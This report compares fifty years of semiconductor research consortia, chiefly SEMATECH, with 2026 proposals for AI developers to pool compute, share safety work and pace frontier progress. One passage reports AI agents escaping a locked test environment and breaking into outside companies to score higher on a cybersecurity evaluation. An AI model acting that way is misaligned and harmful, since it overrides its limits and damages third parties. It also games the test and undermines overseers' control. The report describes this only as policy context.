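# Lessons from semiconductor consortia for coordinating frontier AI compute and safety

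## The chip consortia and the question AI developers now ask

Since the 1970s, competing chipmakers have sometimes pooled money, machines and engineers in consortia, usually with a government as partner. The members of a consortium fund and run some work together but remain separate businesses. Fourteen American chipmakers set up the best-known one, SEMATECH, with federal support in 1987, when Japanese firms were taking their markets. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss coordinating with each other, because many of their executives and researchers fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, and that any company that slows down alone will fall behind. The chip consortia provide fifty years of evidence about what fierce rivals will share and on what terms.

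### Why rival chipmakers shared work

A chip is a small piece of silicon that today carries billions of transistors, the switches that do the computing. Chipmakers build it in layers. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film (lithography), etch the pattern into the surface, deposit new material, and repeat the cycle dozens of times. For decades the industry improved its chips mainly by making the pattern finer. Each finer generation needs new machines, purer materials and cleaner rooms, and a firm has to pay for them before it sells any chips of that generation.

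In the 1980s a new chip plant cost at most hundreds of millions of dollars; a leading plant now costs $20 billion or more. One machine for EUV lithography, which prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, costs well over $100 million, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. These costs are the same whether the plant runs full or half empty, and the equipment becomes outdated within a few years, so a firm recovers its money only by selling in huge volumes. About two dozen companies ran leading-edge plants around 2000, but only three do now: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea, and Intel.

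Research costs follow the same logic, and here rivals can gain by sharing them. Suppose a programme to develop a better etching machine costs $100 million and is worth $30 million to each of ten chipmakers. None will pay for it alone, but if all ten join, each pays $10 million and comes out $20 million ahead. Even when a programme would be worth its cost to a single firm, ten firms running it separately spend ten times as much to learn the same thing.

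The drawback of joint research is that a firm's rivals learn whatever it learns. Joint research therefore works best for knowledge that would give no member a lasting edge. Manufacturing equipment is a good example, because chipmakers buy much of it from the same outside suppliers, so a better machine eventually reaches all of them. This work is usually called pre-competitive research, meaning research on common tools and methods that firms share before they compete with their own products. SEMATECH limited itself to such research and did not work on its members' chip designs.

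A firm also minds less about helping a domestic rival when both are losing to an outside competitor. The American share of chipmaking equipment sales fell from 69 percent in 1983 to 51 percent in 1988, while Japan's rose from 25 to 40 percent, according to *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, an article in The Fulcrum by Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas.

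### Six arrangements

The table sets out the main cases in order of their founding. The sums are round figures in the money of the time.

| Arrangement | Years | Participants | Money | What members shared | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project (Japan) | 1976–1980 | Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, with the trade ministry | About ¥70 billion, some 40 percent of it government subsidy | A joint laboratory for manufacturing methods, above all lithography | Closed on schedule |
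| imec (Belgium) | 1984 to now | The Flemish government, universities, and chip and equipment firms from many countries | Government grants plus fees from industry, which now form the larger part | Research plant and long-running research programmes | Still running |
| SEMATECH (US) | 1987 to the mid-2010s | Fourteen US chipmakers and the Defense Department at the start | About $100 million a year in federal money, matched by members' dues | Research on manufacturing tools and methods, with a research plant in Austin | Federal money stopped in 1996; members carried on, admitted foreign firms and later wound it down |
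| US Memories | 1989–1990 | Seven US computer and chip firms, among them IBM and Intel | About $1 billion planned, never raised | A plant to make memory chips for sale (planned) | Abandoned before construction |
| EUV LLC (US) | 1997 to the early 2000s | Intel, AMD and Motorola, later joined by others, with three US national laboratories | About $250 million, from the companies | Research on EUV lithography and a prototype machine | Wound down after the prototype worked; ASML later brought the technology to market |
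| National Semiconductor Technology Center (US) | Congress authorised it in 2020 and funded it in 2022 | The Commerce Department and Natcast, a non-profit operator with industry and university members | Up to $7.4 billion in federal money promised | Research and prototyping facilities (largely planned) | The department took control of the money back from Natcast in 2025 |

Most of these consortia shared research. The exception was US Memories, whose founders wanted to make and sell a product together but could not find enough investors. The role of government also varied. The Japanese and US governments subsidised companies, whereas in EUV LLC the companies paid government laboratories to do the work.

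The founders also all wanted faster progress. Japan's firms wanted to catch up with IBM, SEMATECH's members wanted to catch up with Japan, and Intel and its partners wanted to keep shrinking chip patterns after existing lithography reached its limit. This matters for comparisons with AI because the loudest calls for coordination in 2026 came from people who wanted to slow development down.

### Frontier compute and who controls it

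"Compute" is the AI industry's word for processing capacity. To train a model, a developer runs an immense number of small calculations over text, images and other data, adjusting the model along the way. Running the finished model for customers also takes compute. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) traces how researchers came to do this work on graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed these chips to draw computer graphics, and a GPU splits a job across many cores that work in parallel. In 2012 three researchers entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest and became the first to bring the error rate below 25 percent.

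AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, now use clusters of many thousands of advanced chips wired together to work as one machine. "Frontier compute" refers to clusters of this size.

A few firms control AI compute at several levels. Nvidia designs most of the chips, though Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, using ASML's machines. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle own many of the largest data centres. Google and Meta train models on their own clusters, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, some of which build competing models. The US government also uses export rules to restrict who may buy the best chips.

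The chip industry of 1987 is an awkward comparison for AI developers. A chipmaker then owned its plants and could keep its production lines separate from whatever it lent to a joint laboratory. An AI developer cannot divide its resources as cleanly, because the same cluster can train the next model, run a safety team's experiments or serve paying customers, and time spent on one use is unavailable for the others. Some developers also rent their clusters and would have to ask the owner before lending them to anyone.

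### How coordination became a live question in 2026

The worry behind the debate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described it on June 4 in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They report that by May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Favaro and Clark think this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. They do not think full self-improvement has arrived or is inevitable. They want the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development, and they expect Anthropic would do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

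Favaro and Clark think a pause by one company alone would mostly change who is in front. Under their conditions, several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide in advance what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Checking is the hardest part. Favaro and Clark point out that a developer can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, that the inputs to training have many other uses, and that a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. Arms-control treaties show that verification is possible, but those verification systems took decades to build.

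On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a short joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

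The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the ability to pause later rather than a pause now. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, so this was not simply a dispute between staff and management.

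Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would rather that all hold back than that none do, yet each gains by racing whatever the others choose, so all of them race. If so, better monitoring would not be enough, because a company that could see its rivals pausing would still do best to carry on. Anthropic's conditional offer fits a different game, called an assurance game, in which each player is content to hold back as long as the others do and races only out of fear that they won't. Verification could solve that problem almost by itself. Which game the companies are in depends on how much each thinks it would lose if it or a rival built something its builder could not control, and public statements are weak evidence of that.

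In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued for slowing down now. AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI had sped progress up sharply since about the summer, Amodei wrote, and the OpenAI break-in showed what a more capable swarm of agents might do. The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic bound itself to this step at once.
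2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The aim is to gain time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on this work. Some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult, because antitrust laws restrain agreements among competitors, and would need government support.

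Altman and Elon Musk endorsed a slowdown within days, but the agreement was more limited than it appeared. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Altman said that OpenAI would also take in evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would write the rules for everybody "behind an antitrust waiver". Any consortium of leading firms invites that complaint, but it is stronger here than it was for SEMATECH, whose members shared research and had no say over how fast outsiders could move.

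By then the companies had begun to talk. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, and compared this to how airlines cooperate to prevent crashes. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, mentions no written terms, shared facility or limit on any company's training runs. At the end of the month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By November, Amodei was proposing speed limits in law (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

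### Three proposals that people run together

"Coordination" in this debate covers at least three different things.

Pooling compute means putting computing capacity under joint control for shared use. For example, several developers might fund one cluster for testing dangerous capabilities, or a government might buy capacity and open it to many users. Pooling saves money and widens access. It doesn't slow any developer down, and a well-run pool could easily speed up its members.

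Conditional access means that a firm may use a scarce resource only while it meets stated terms, such as testing its models or securing them against theft. It requires a gatekeeper that can refuse access, which could be a cloud company, a chip supplier, a government, or a consortium that owns something its members cannot do without. The developers do not have to agree with one another, as long as each wants the resource enough to accept the terms.

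Limits on progress are agreements among developers to advance more slowly than they otherwise would. They consist only of that agreement, which exposes the parties to antitrust law because a promise among competitors to develop or release less can look like an ordinary cartel. They are also the hardest of these proposals to check. A consortium knows at once when a member has not paid its dues or sent its engineers, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept a promise to hold back.

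People conflate these ideas partly because they can be combined. Access to a pooled cluster could be made conditional, and a gatekeeper that meters compute could help verify a limit. Still, each can succeed or fail without the others, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. SEMATECH's members shared a research plant, which is some evidence about pooling but very little about whether they would have agreed to delay their next chip.

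The calls of 2026 mostly concern limits on AI progress and ways to check that they are kept. Anthropic's June essay and "Pacing the Frontier" both address this, and Amodei's plan has the same aim but adds evaluators and common standards. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, an outside critic, proposed something closer to control over access. She thinks international coordination is highly unrealistic at present, but suggested to Huamani and Chan that governments could restrict the electricity, water and other resources that data centres depend on.

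Frazier's article in The Fulcrum invokes SEMATECH by name, but for a different purpose from these three. Its "SEMATECH for AI" would fund pre-competitive research that the market undersupplies, share the results widely and close when its work was done. It would pool money and talent, but the article does not propose shared compute or safety terms for members. Frazier wants American AI to keep pace with geopolitical rivals, and contrasts the idea with "compliance checklists or precautionary bans". Frazier uses the analogy to argue for faster development, which was also SEMATECH's aim.

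Some of the research topics Frazier lists suit a consortium better than others. Evaluations of what models can do resemble chipmaking equipment, in that every developer needs them and a better test gives no developer much of an edge over the others. Frazier also lists new approaches to AI beyond large language models, but a developer that found one would have a very valuable product and little apparent reason to share the discovery with its rivals.

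## How SEMATECH divided shared work from private work

The fourteen competing chipmakers that founded SEMATECH had to decide which work to share and which to keep private. They set some of these boundaries in the charter and by-laws and learned the rest by trial. The members set out to develop whole manufacturing processes together, but they would not share enough for this to work. By 1990 they had moved more than half the budget to outside projects, most of them with their equipment and materials suppliers.

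### Dues, votes and borrowed engineers

SEMATECH members paid an annual fee of one percent of their chip sales in the previous year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to *SEMATECH 1990* (Mayer 1990), a review for the federal advisory council on the consortium. A company with $600 million in sales paid $6 million, while one with $3 billion paid the $15 million maximum, or half a percent of its sales. *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer 1989) reports that each member had a vote on the board, so a small company could have a vote while paying a fifteenth of what the largest members paid.

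The Defense Department attached conditions to its matching money. Its *Memorandum of Understanding* with SEMATECH, signed in May 1988, capped money from all levels of government at half the cost of the research. SEMATECH had to consult the department on a yearly operating plan and open its records to federal auditors. The department could use the results as a member could, and could pass them to its contractors for military work but not for commercial use.

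This money came as grants rather than through a procurement contract, which would have fixed the work and milestones in advance. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, treats the looser terms as one reason SEMATECH could later change direction. A manager from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, sat on the board without a vote, and people from industry made the decisions. The board set policy and chose the chief executive, an executive technical advisory board set research priorities, and smaller advisory boards guided particular projects. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, credited its members' leadership and the close involvement of their senior executives for how well the consortium worked.

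Members also lent staff in proportion to their financial share (GAO, *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities*, 1989). These assignees typically spent six to 30 months at the consortium before returning to their companies. CSIS estimates that they made up roughly 220 of the 650 to 700 staff in the early years. Counts from the time differ. GAO's *Federal Research* (1989) found 181 assignees in management and engineering posts, while Webre's *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation* (1990), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, reported that assignees were half of a staff of 550.

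Assignees did research in Austin and made sure the results reached the member companies. They also brought their employers' best practices to SEMATECH. Some brought pet projects as well, and SEMATECH set up an investment council to stop managers from competing to hand out contracts.

SEMATECH depended on its member companies sending good engineers, which was hard for the smaller ones. William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH from 1990 to 1997, recalled in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* that companies that gave returning engineers no promotion, bonus or recognition tended to lose them to competitors.

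The rules on what these engineers could discuss were strictest about products. SEMATECH's charter barred it from selling chips, and its by-laws barred it from considering how individual members developed, marketed or priced theirs. Mayer described SEMATECH's only product as "generic technology", meaning general knowledge of how to make chips. That definition left much unclear, because companies keep much of what they know about making chips secret.

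### Why members would not share their processes

A chipmaker's process is the full recipe for turning a blank wafer into working chips, including the order of the steps, the machines, the materials and many settings. A better process has a higher yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Mayer gives yields as low as 10 or 15 percent in early production of a complex chip and 80 percent or more once the maker has experience. At those rates, a wafer with room for 200 chips produces 20 to 30 good ones at first and 160 or more later, for roughly the same cost. A company that has raised its yield this way has an advantage its competitors cannot buy from a supplier.

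SEMATECH's founders planned to develop this knowledge together and share it. They would build production lines in Austin for three successive generations of chips, perfect the processes there, and transfer them to members in large, complete pieces. IBM and AT&T each supplied a process for a different kind of memory chip. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that this did not work well. Some members expected to receive the next generation of technology and others expected joint research on manufacturing, so the consortium spent heavily on production lines and made little progress.

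The members were also unwilling to share much, because the processes in question were critical to their success against each other. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) gives this as the main reason for SEMATECH's change of course. Spencer remembered an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet", but engineers can't learn from each other if every company gives that instruction.

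SEMATECH also faced a practical obstacle. Engineers improve a process by running it at high volume on a real product, so members would have had to supply chip designs as well, and Mayer was unsure they would. Robert Noyce, then SEMATECH's chief executive, believed the consortium could pay for a complete production line only by selling the chips, which the charter prohibited. That ban kept SEMATECH out of its members' markets, but it also limited what the consortium could learn about manufacturing.

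The plan partly succeeded. IBM and AT&T handed over working processes, perhaps because both made chips largely for their own equipment and had less to fear from companies that sold chips. SEMATECH used these processes to demonstrate the first of its three planned generations in 1989. For the later generations, its engineers designed a generic process purely for demonstrations, which no member used commercially. *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) also concludes that the original aims proved hard to achieve.

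### Why suppliers were safer ground

In June 1989 SEMATECH reorganised itself around outside projects. Their share of the budget rose from 20 percent in 1988 to a planned 53 percent, or $137 million, in 1990. The 1990 figure includes work at universities and national laboratories. Webre counted only research contracts and put their share at 15 to 20 percent in the original budget and 35 percent in 1990.

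Part of the reason was that American suppliers were in trouble. By 1989, four of the world's top five equipment suppliers were Japanese, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1990). American chipmakers complained that some of these firms delivered advanced machines to them at least two years late. No single chipmaker could afford to keep a domestic alternative in business.

Working with suppliers also suited a group of rivals because every member could buy the better machines. The members would then depend less on foreign suppliers with ties to the members' competitors, and each could still compete on what it did with the machines. Webre concluded that consortium members can agree on a plan of work when it affects competition among their suppliers but not among themselves.

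In the most important of its new projects, SEMATECH planned to buy 15 to 20 lithography machines from GCA, an American manufacturer that had lost most of its customers, and place them with five or more members. The members would run the machines on their own production lines, compare them with foreign ones, help improve them, and share the resulting technology. No member had to show a competitor the chips it was making, but Mayer called it a difficult question how far data from a member's own factory should circulate. GCA later closed despite SEMATECH's help.

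The arrangement shifted much of the conflict to the suppliers, who worried that their secrets would leak to competitors. Because of disputes over who would own the results, SEMATECH had signed only three contracts by the middle of 1989. It then began to negotiate ownership case by case and signed fourteen more by the end of the year. Suppliers generally kept the intellectual property, and Ham and colleagues report that most projects moved to the suppliers' own sites. SEMATECH also aimed to sustain one strong American producer in each main category of equipment, and its director of supplier relations openly agreed that backing GCA meant turning away from the few others in lithography.

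The change also suited some members better than others. The largest members already had advanced processes and mainly wanted American suppliers to survive, whereas smaller members had joined hoping to receive those processes. Micron, one of the smaller members, left in 1992.

The work also became more short-term. About 80 percent of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Mayer saw the same tendency in other consortia that answered to the market. AI safety research could follow the same pattern, because company managers would feel the same pressure to fund whatever helps with the next model. Some of the most important safety problems may take more than three years to solve.

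Japan's VLSI project had separated shared work from private work in a similar way a decade earlier, partly by using separate buildings. Its joint laboratory handled problems that every chipmaker faced. Most of the work took place in laboratories run by two groups of companies: Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric in one, and NEC and Toshiba in the other. Their work was closer to the chips the companies planned to build. This arrangement required less trust than SEMATECH's first plan, because a company could take part without sharing its best process with competitors. According to Ham and colleagues, the members of both consortia competed in the same market but concentrated their joint projects on production tools.

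### Blind benchmarking

SEMATECH did find a way for members to learn from each other's factories without opening them. In blind benchmarking, members compared about 50 measures of their performance anonymously. An exercise of this kind runs in four steps:

1. The members choose the measures and agree how to calculate each one, so that the figures are comparable.
2. Each company sends its figures to a coordinator that all of them trust.
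3. The coordinator replaces the company names with codes and sends everyone the full set.
4. Each company finds its own figures and looks for measures on which it trails.

CSIS gives the example of a chipmaker that saw from the figures that its electricity cost more than everyone else's, and then persuaded its power company to charge less. It didn't need to know which member paid least to learn that a lower price was possible.

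A company can learn from a benchmark that it lags, but not how to catch up, so SEMATECH also ran councils where members compared methods. After one company found that pumps consumed most of a machine's power, a SEMATECH team worked out with the machine's maker which pumps could idle and when. A 2011 Federal Register notice describes councils at SEMATECH's manufacturing subsidiary where managers still met to benchmark their operations.

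### Which AI safety work rivals could share

Mayer warned against treating SEMATECH as a model for every industry. Its early progress depended partly on having goals that were far enough from products for members to cooperate, yet close enough to be useful. AI safety work varies widely in how close it is to products.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways developers could cooperate, including joint testing, reporting incidents and near-misses, and exchanging safety methods. Developers have begun to do some of this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, though Felstead found few public details of how it works. The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise.

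The table sorts six kinds of work by how much a developer would probably lose by sharing them. Nobody has measured these losses, so the order is a judgement about what a competitor could do with each kind of work.

| Kind of work | What a rival would gain | Likely loss to the developer | A safer way to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Tests that it needs anyway | Low | Share the method but keep some test questions secret, so that nobody trains on them |
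| Security practice | Better protection against theft and sabotage | Low if the advice stays general | Describe attacks and defences without exposing anyone's systems |
| Incident reports | Early warning of faults its own models may have | Little technical loss, but possible lawsuits and bad publicity | Report through a neutral body that removes names |
| Interpretability tools | Ways to study what happens inside a model | Moderate | Share the tools but not findings about unreleased models |
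| Training methods | Part of the recipe for a better product | High | Release selected safety techniques |
| Model weights | The model itself | Close to total | Let testers use the model without taking a copy |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. Most testing doesn't require developers to share them. In the 2025 pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic each sent test questions to the other's models and studied the answers, so neither had to hand over weights.

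Even evaluations are not entirely safe to share, because developers can also train models on a test that a computer can grade automatically. A very good test of hacking ability, for example, could help a rival train a model to hack better.

Training methods are the AI counterpart of the chipmakers' processes. A technique that makes a model follow its instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful to customers, so developers cannot easily share the safety benefit without also giving competitors the commercial one. If they behave as SEMATECH's members did, they will readily share tests and security advice but hold back much of what they know about making a model behave well.

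In the chip industry, this secrecy harmed only competitors. A rival without Intel's process might have poor yields and lose money. But if an AI developer keeps a safety technique secret and a rival's model causes a serious accident, the public and the first developer may be harmed too. This gives AI developers a reason to share that chipmakers never had. The strength of that reason depends on how likely they think such an accident is and how much commercial advantage they would give up by sharing their safety techniques.

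Developers might get around the problem by turning to suppliers, as SEMATECH did. They could jointly pay outside firms to build better evaluations, monitoring software and protection against theft, and then all buy the results. The division between suppliers and customers would be less clear than it was in chips, because Google sells computing capacity to some of the developers it competes with and would be both buyer and supplier in any contract for safer data centres.

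### Anonymity among five developers

Blind benchmarking looks attractive for safety because a developer may want to know whether it lags without announcing it. Suppose five developers agree on three measures. The first is the time they take to fix a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, after someone reports it. The others are the share of harmful requests in a common test that the model carries out, and the share of AI agents' work inside the company that a monitoring system checks. These figures are invented:

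| Code | Hours to fix a jailbreak | Harmful requests carried out | Agents' work monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 2% | 95% |
| Q | 12 | 1% | 60% |
| R | 20 | 4% | 90% |
| S | 30 | 3% | 85% |
| T | 90 | 2% | 40% |

Developer T learns that its fixes are far too slow. Developer Q scored best on the common test and might have thought it was the safest of the five, but it now sees that three others monitor much more of their agents' work. Both can act on this without knowing who the others are.

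Developers could probably work out whose figures they were reading. A SEMATECH member looking at another company's figures had thirteen candidates, so a blind guess would be right about 8 percent of the time. With five developers the chance is 25 percent, and with four it is 33 percent. Real guesses would be much more accurate, because developers publish safety reports and engineers move between companies. If Q had once told customers that it fixes jailbreaks in 12 hours, other developers could use that number to identify its row and see the weak monitoring it had told nobody about. The other rows would then be easier to guess.

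Shuffling each column separately would help, since a known figure in one column would no longer reveal the rest of the row. Publishing only averages could still expose one developer's figure if the others shared theirs. The average time to fix a jailbreak here is 32 hours, or 160 hours in total across the five developers, so P, Q, R and S could subtract their combined 70 hours and work out that T took 90. A coordinator could instead tell each developer only its own rank. That protects everyone better, but T would learn only that it was last, not that it was 60 hours behind the next slowest.

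Developers might also report false figures. A chipmaker had little to gain by misreporting its electricity price, but an AI developer that fears a leak, a lawsuit or a new regulation has a reason to make its safety record look better than it is. An outside evaluator could run the common test and check the other numbers, and the evaluators that Anthropic agreed in September to admit would have the access to do so. The evaluator would know which developer each figure came from, so the developers would rely on its discretion more than on the codes.

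Anonymity also limits what the exercise can achieve. The exercise helps a developer that wants to improve, as it helped the chipmaker with the high electricity bill. But it cannot support a promise such as "we will hold back if you do", because a developer making that promise has to know which rivals are not holding back.

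## What shared research achieved and who learned from it

SEMATECH's members were mostly satisfied with the consortium but never kept consistent records of what they gained from it. Economists have since tried to measure its effects, chiefly by comparing members with other chipmakers. Their results suggest that members spent less on research than they otherwise would have, which could mean that they stopped duplicating each other's work or that they did less research. Much of what SEMATECH learned also reached firms that had never paid dues.

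### What members thought they gained

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that Intel believed SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, in return for contributions of about $17 million a year. Nearly 20 years after the consortium's founding, one of its strategists put members' annual return at 540 percent, according to *SEMATECH's collaborative model* in Silicon Semiconductor. Both figures come from organisations with a reason to show that the money was well spent.

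Link, Teece and Finan (1996) were more careful in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*. They sampled projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993, asked member companies what the results were worth to them, and calculated a rate of return on the investment. The study counted benefits as zero for companies that would not give a figure, so it probably understates the return. The companies that did answer were partly guessing, since none had tracked the benefits as they arose. In *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, Link and Finan (1997) explain that such studies are rare because consortium managers and members thought the results would lack rigour.

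Members' payments are better evidence of SEMATECH's value than their statements. When federal funding ended in 1996, members could have closed SEMATECH or let it shrink to half its size, but private funding rose from about $100 million a year to about $160 million in 1997 and 1998, according to Ham and colleagues, though this includes dues from foreign firms in a joint project. The companies that stayed evidently thought membership was worth the full price. Other American chipmakers were less impressed. Gordon Moore told a National Research Council symposium that essentially no new American company had joined, although many had started up since 1987.

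### Did members do less research?

Irwin and Klenow set out two reasons why a chipmaker might join a consortium. The first is commitment. Some research benefits the whole industry, so each firm is tempted to leave it to the others, and a consortium binds them all to pay for it. If firms join for this reason, members' total research spending should rise, by at most the one percent of sales they paid in dues. The second reason is sharing. Firms that had been doing the same research separately can do it once, so their spending should fall.

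To see which happened, Irwin and Klenow used company accounts from 1970 to 1993 for 71 American firms whose main business was chips or related devices. Only six of SEMATECH's 14 founding members were among them, because companies such as IBM had other main businesses. They calculated each firm's research spending as a share of its sales and estimated how much higher or lower that share was while the firm belonged to SEMATECH. They allowed for the firm's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and anything that affected all the firms in a given year.

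SEMATECH membership was associated with a relative reduction of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales. At members' 1991 sales, a 1.4-point reduction comes to about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of all research spending in the sample. This is an estimate of how much more members would have spent without SEMATECH. Their average spending rose after 1988, from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales, but non-members' rose much faster, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

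A simple formula shows how a fairly small consortium could have had such a large effect. Irwin and Klenow define a firm's effective research as:

own research + (1 + λ) × θ × all members' dues

Here λ is the government's contribution for each dollar of dues, which was about one dollar, and θ is how much a dollar spent at SEMATECH was worth to the firm compared with a dollar of its own research. Suppose 14 members of equal size each pay one percent of sales in dues. With the government's match, the pool equals 28 percent of one member's sales. If θ is only 0.1, the pool gives each member the equivalent of research worth 2.8 percent of its sales. The member can cut its own research by that amount with no loss of knowledge and, after paying dues, save 1.8 percent of its sales.

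Irwin and Klenow concluded that sharing explained the evidence better than commitment. But lower spending could also mean that the industry was learning less. Suppose two chipmakers each spend $60 million on research into manufacturing tools and $40 million on research into their own products. They then replace their separate tool research with a $60 million joint programme and split the cost, so each company's total research spending falls from $100 million to $70 million. If both had been running the same etching experiments, they lose nothing. But if one had been working on etching and the other on cleaning wafers, a joint programme that covers only etching ends the cleaning research, even though the companies' accounts look the same as in the first case.

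Companies in a consortium can also have reasons to spend less on research. If members choose their own contributions, each may pay little and rely on the others, which is why SEMATECH's dues were compulsory. If one firm's research mainly takes customers from another, firms that set their research budgets together will all want smaller ones. SEMATECH didn't limit what members spent on their own research, so any such coordination would have been informal.

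Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reexamined the same data and found serious errors in the published results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of estimates, and an estimate that weighted all firms equally was printed as a fall of about one percentage point when it should have been a hundredth of a point. The estimate that gave more weight to larger firms still showed a fall of about 1.5 points, so the evidence for lower spending comes mainly from the big companies.

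The comparison group was also a poor match for SEMATECH's members. Of the 71 firms, 11 made only simple components such as single transistors, 10 designed chips but did not manufacture them, and 12 were not directly involved in producing chips. All six SEMATECH members belonged to a group of 11 broad-based manufacturers. When Flamm and Wang analyzed only that group, they could not distinguish the effect of membership from chance. They then added 46 firms and five more years of data, which should have made the estimates more precise, but the margins of error grew. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

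Flamm and Wang also showed that pure sharing, in which companies join only to avoid duplication, can raise spending. In a version of their example with invented figures, two companies each need $60 million of groundwork before they can begin a $50 million project that would earn $100 million. Neither will start, because it would lose $10 million. If they split the cost of the groundwork, each spends $80 million in total and earns $100 million, so both go ahead, and research spending rises from nothing to $160 million. Sharing therefore lowers spending only if joint research replaces members' own research instead of making it more worthwhile, and nobody has tested whether it did so at SEMATECH.

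The disagreement affects the case for public money. Irwin and Klenow argued that sharing does not justify a subsidy, because firms that save money by cooperating will do so anyway. Flamm and Wang replied that an inventor can rarely charge every user what an invention is worth to them, so firms may fund too little research even when none of it leaks. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired Moore's session at the symposium, thought companies would probably not have formed SEMATECH without the government, whose involvement made them unwilling to be left out.

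Irwin and Klenow also examined profits and productivity, with less clear results. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales relative to non-members', several times the estimated saving on research, so something else probably raised them too. Growth in output per worker varied so much from year to year that the data could not show whether SEMATECH had affected it.

### Evidence from Japan

*When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) studied a larger sample of about 145 consortia, in many industries, that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. It measured results by patents instead of spending. Patent office officials matched each consortium's goals to the relevant patent classes, and Branstetter and Sakakibara counted the patents that participating firms took out in those classes before, during and after the project. They did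 the same for comparable firms that had not taken part.

Participants and outsiders both patented more once a consortium began. Outsiders may have learned from the consortium, or governments may have chosen fields that were about to grow quickly anyway. Participants' patenting rose more than outsiders', but the extra gain was only about 5 percent in the strictest comparison, which allowed for lasting differences between firms and between projects. That comparison used American patents, which Japanese companies tended to seek only for their more promising ideas.

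The timing of the patents suggests that firms sometimes got around the rules on who owned them. Participants' advantage in patenting levelled off or shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when most projects were ending, and then grew again. For much of the period, the government required patents from joint research to go to the consortium instead of the company whose engineers made the discovery. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies held back useful ideas until the consortium had closed and they could own the patents.

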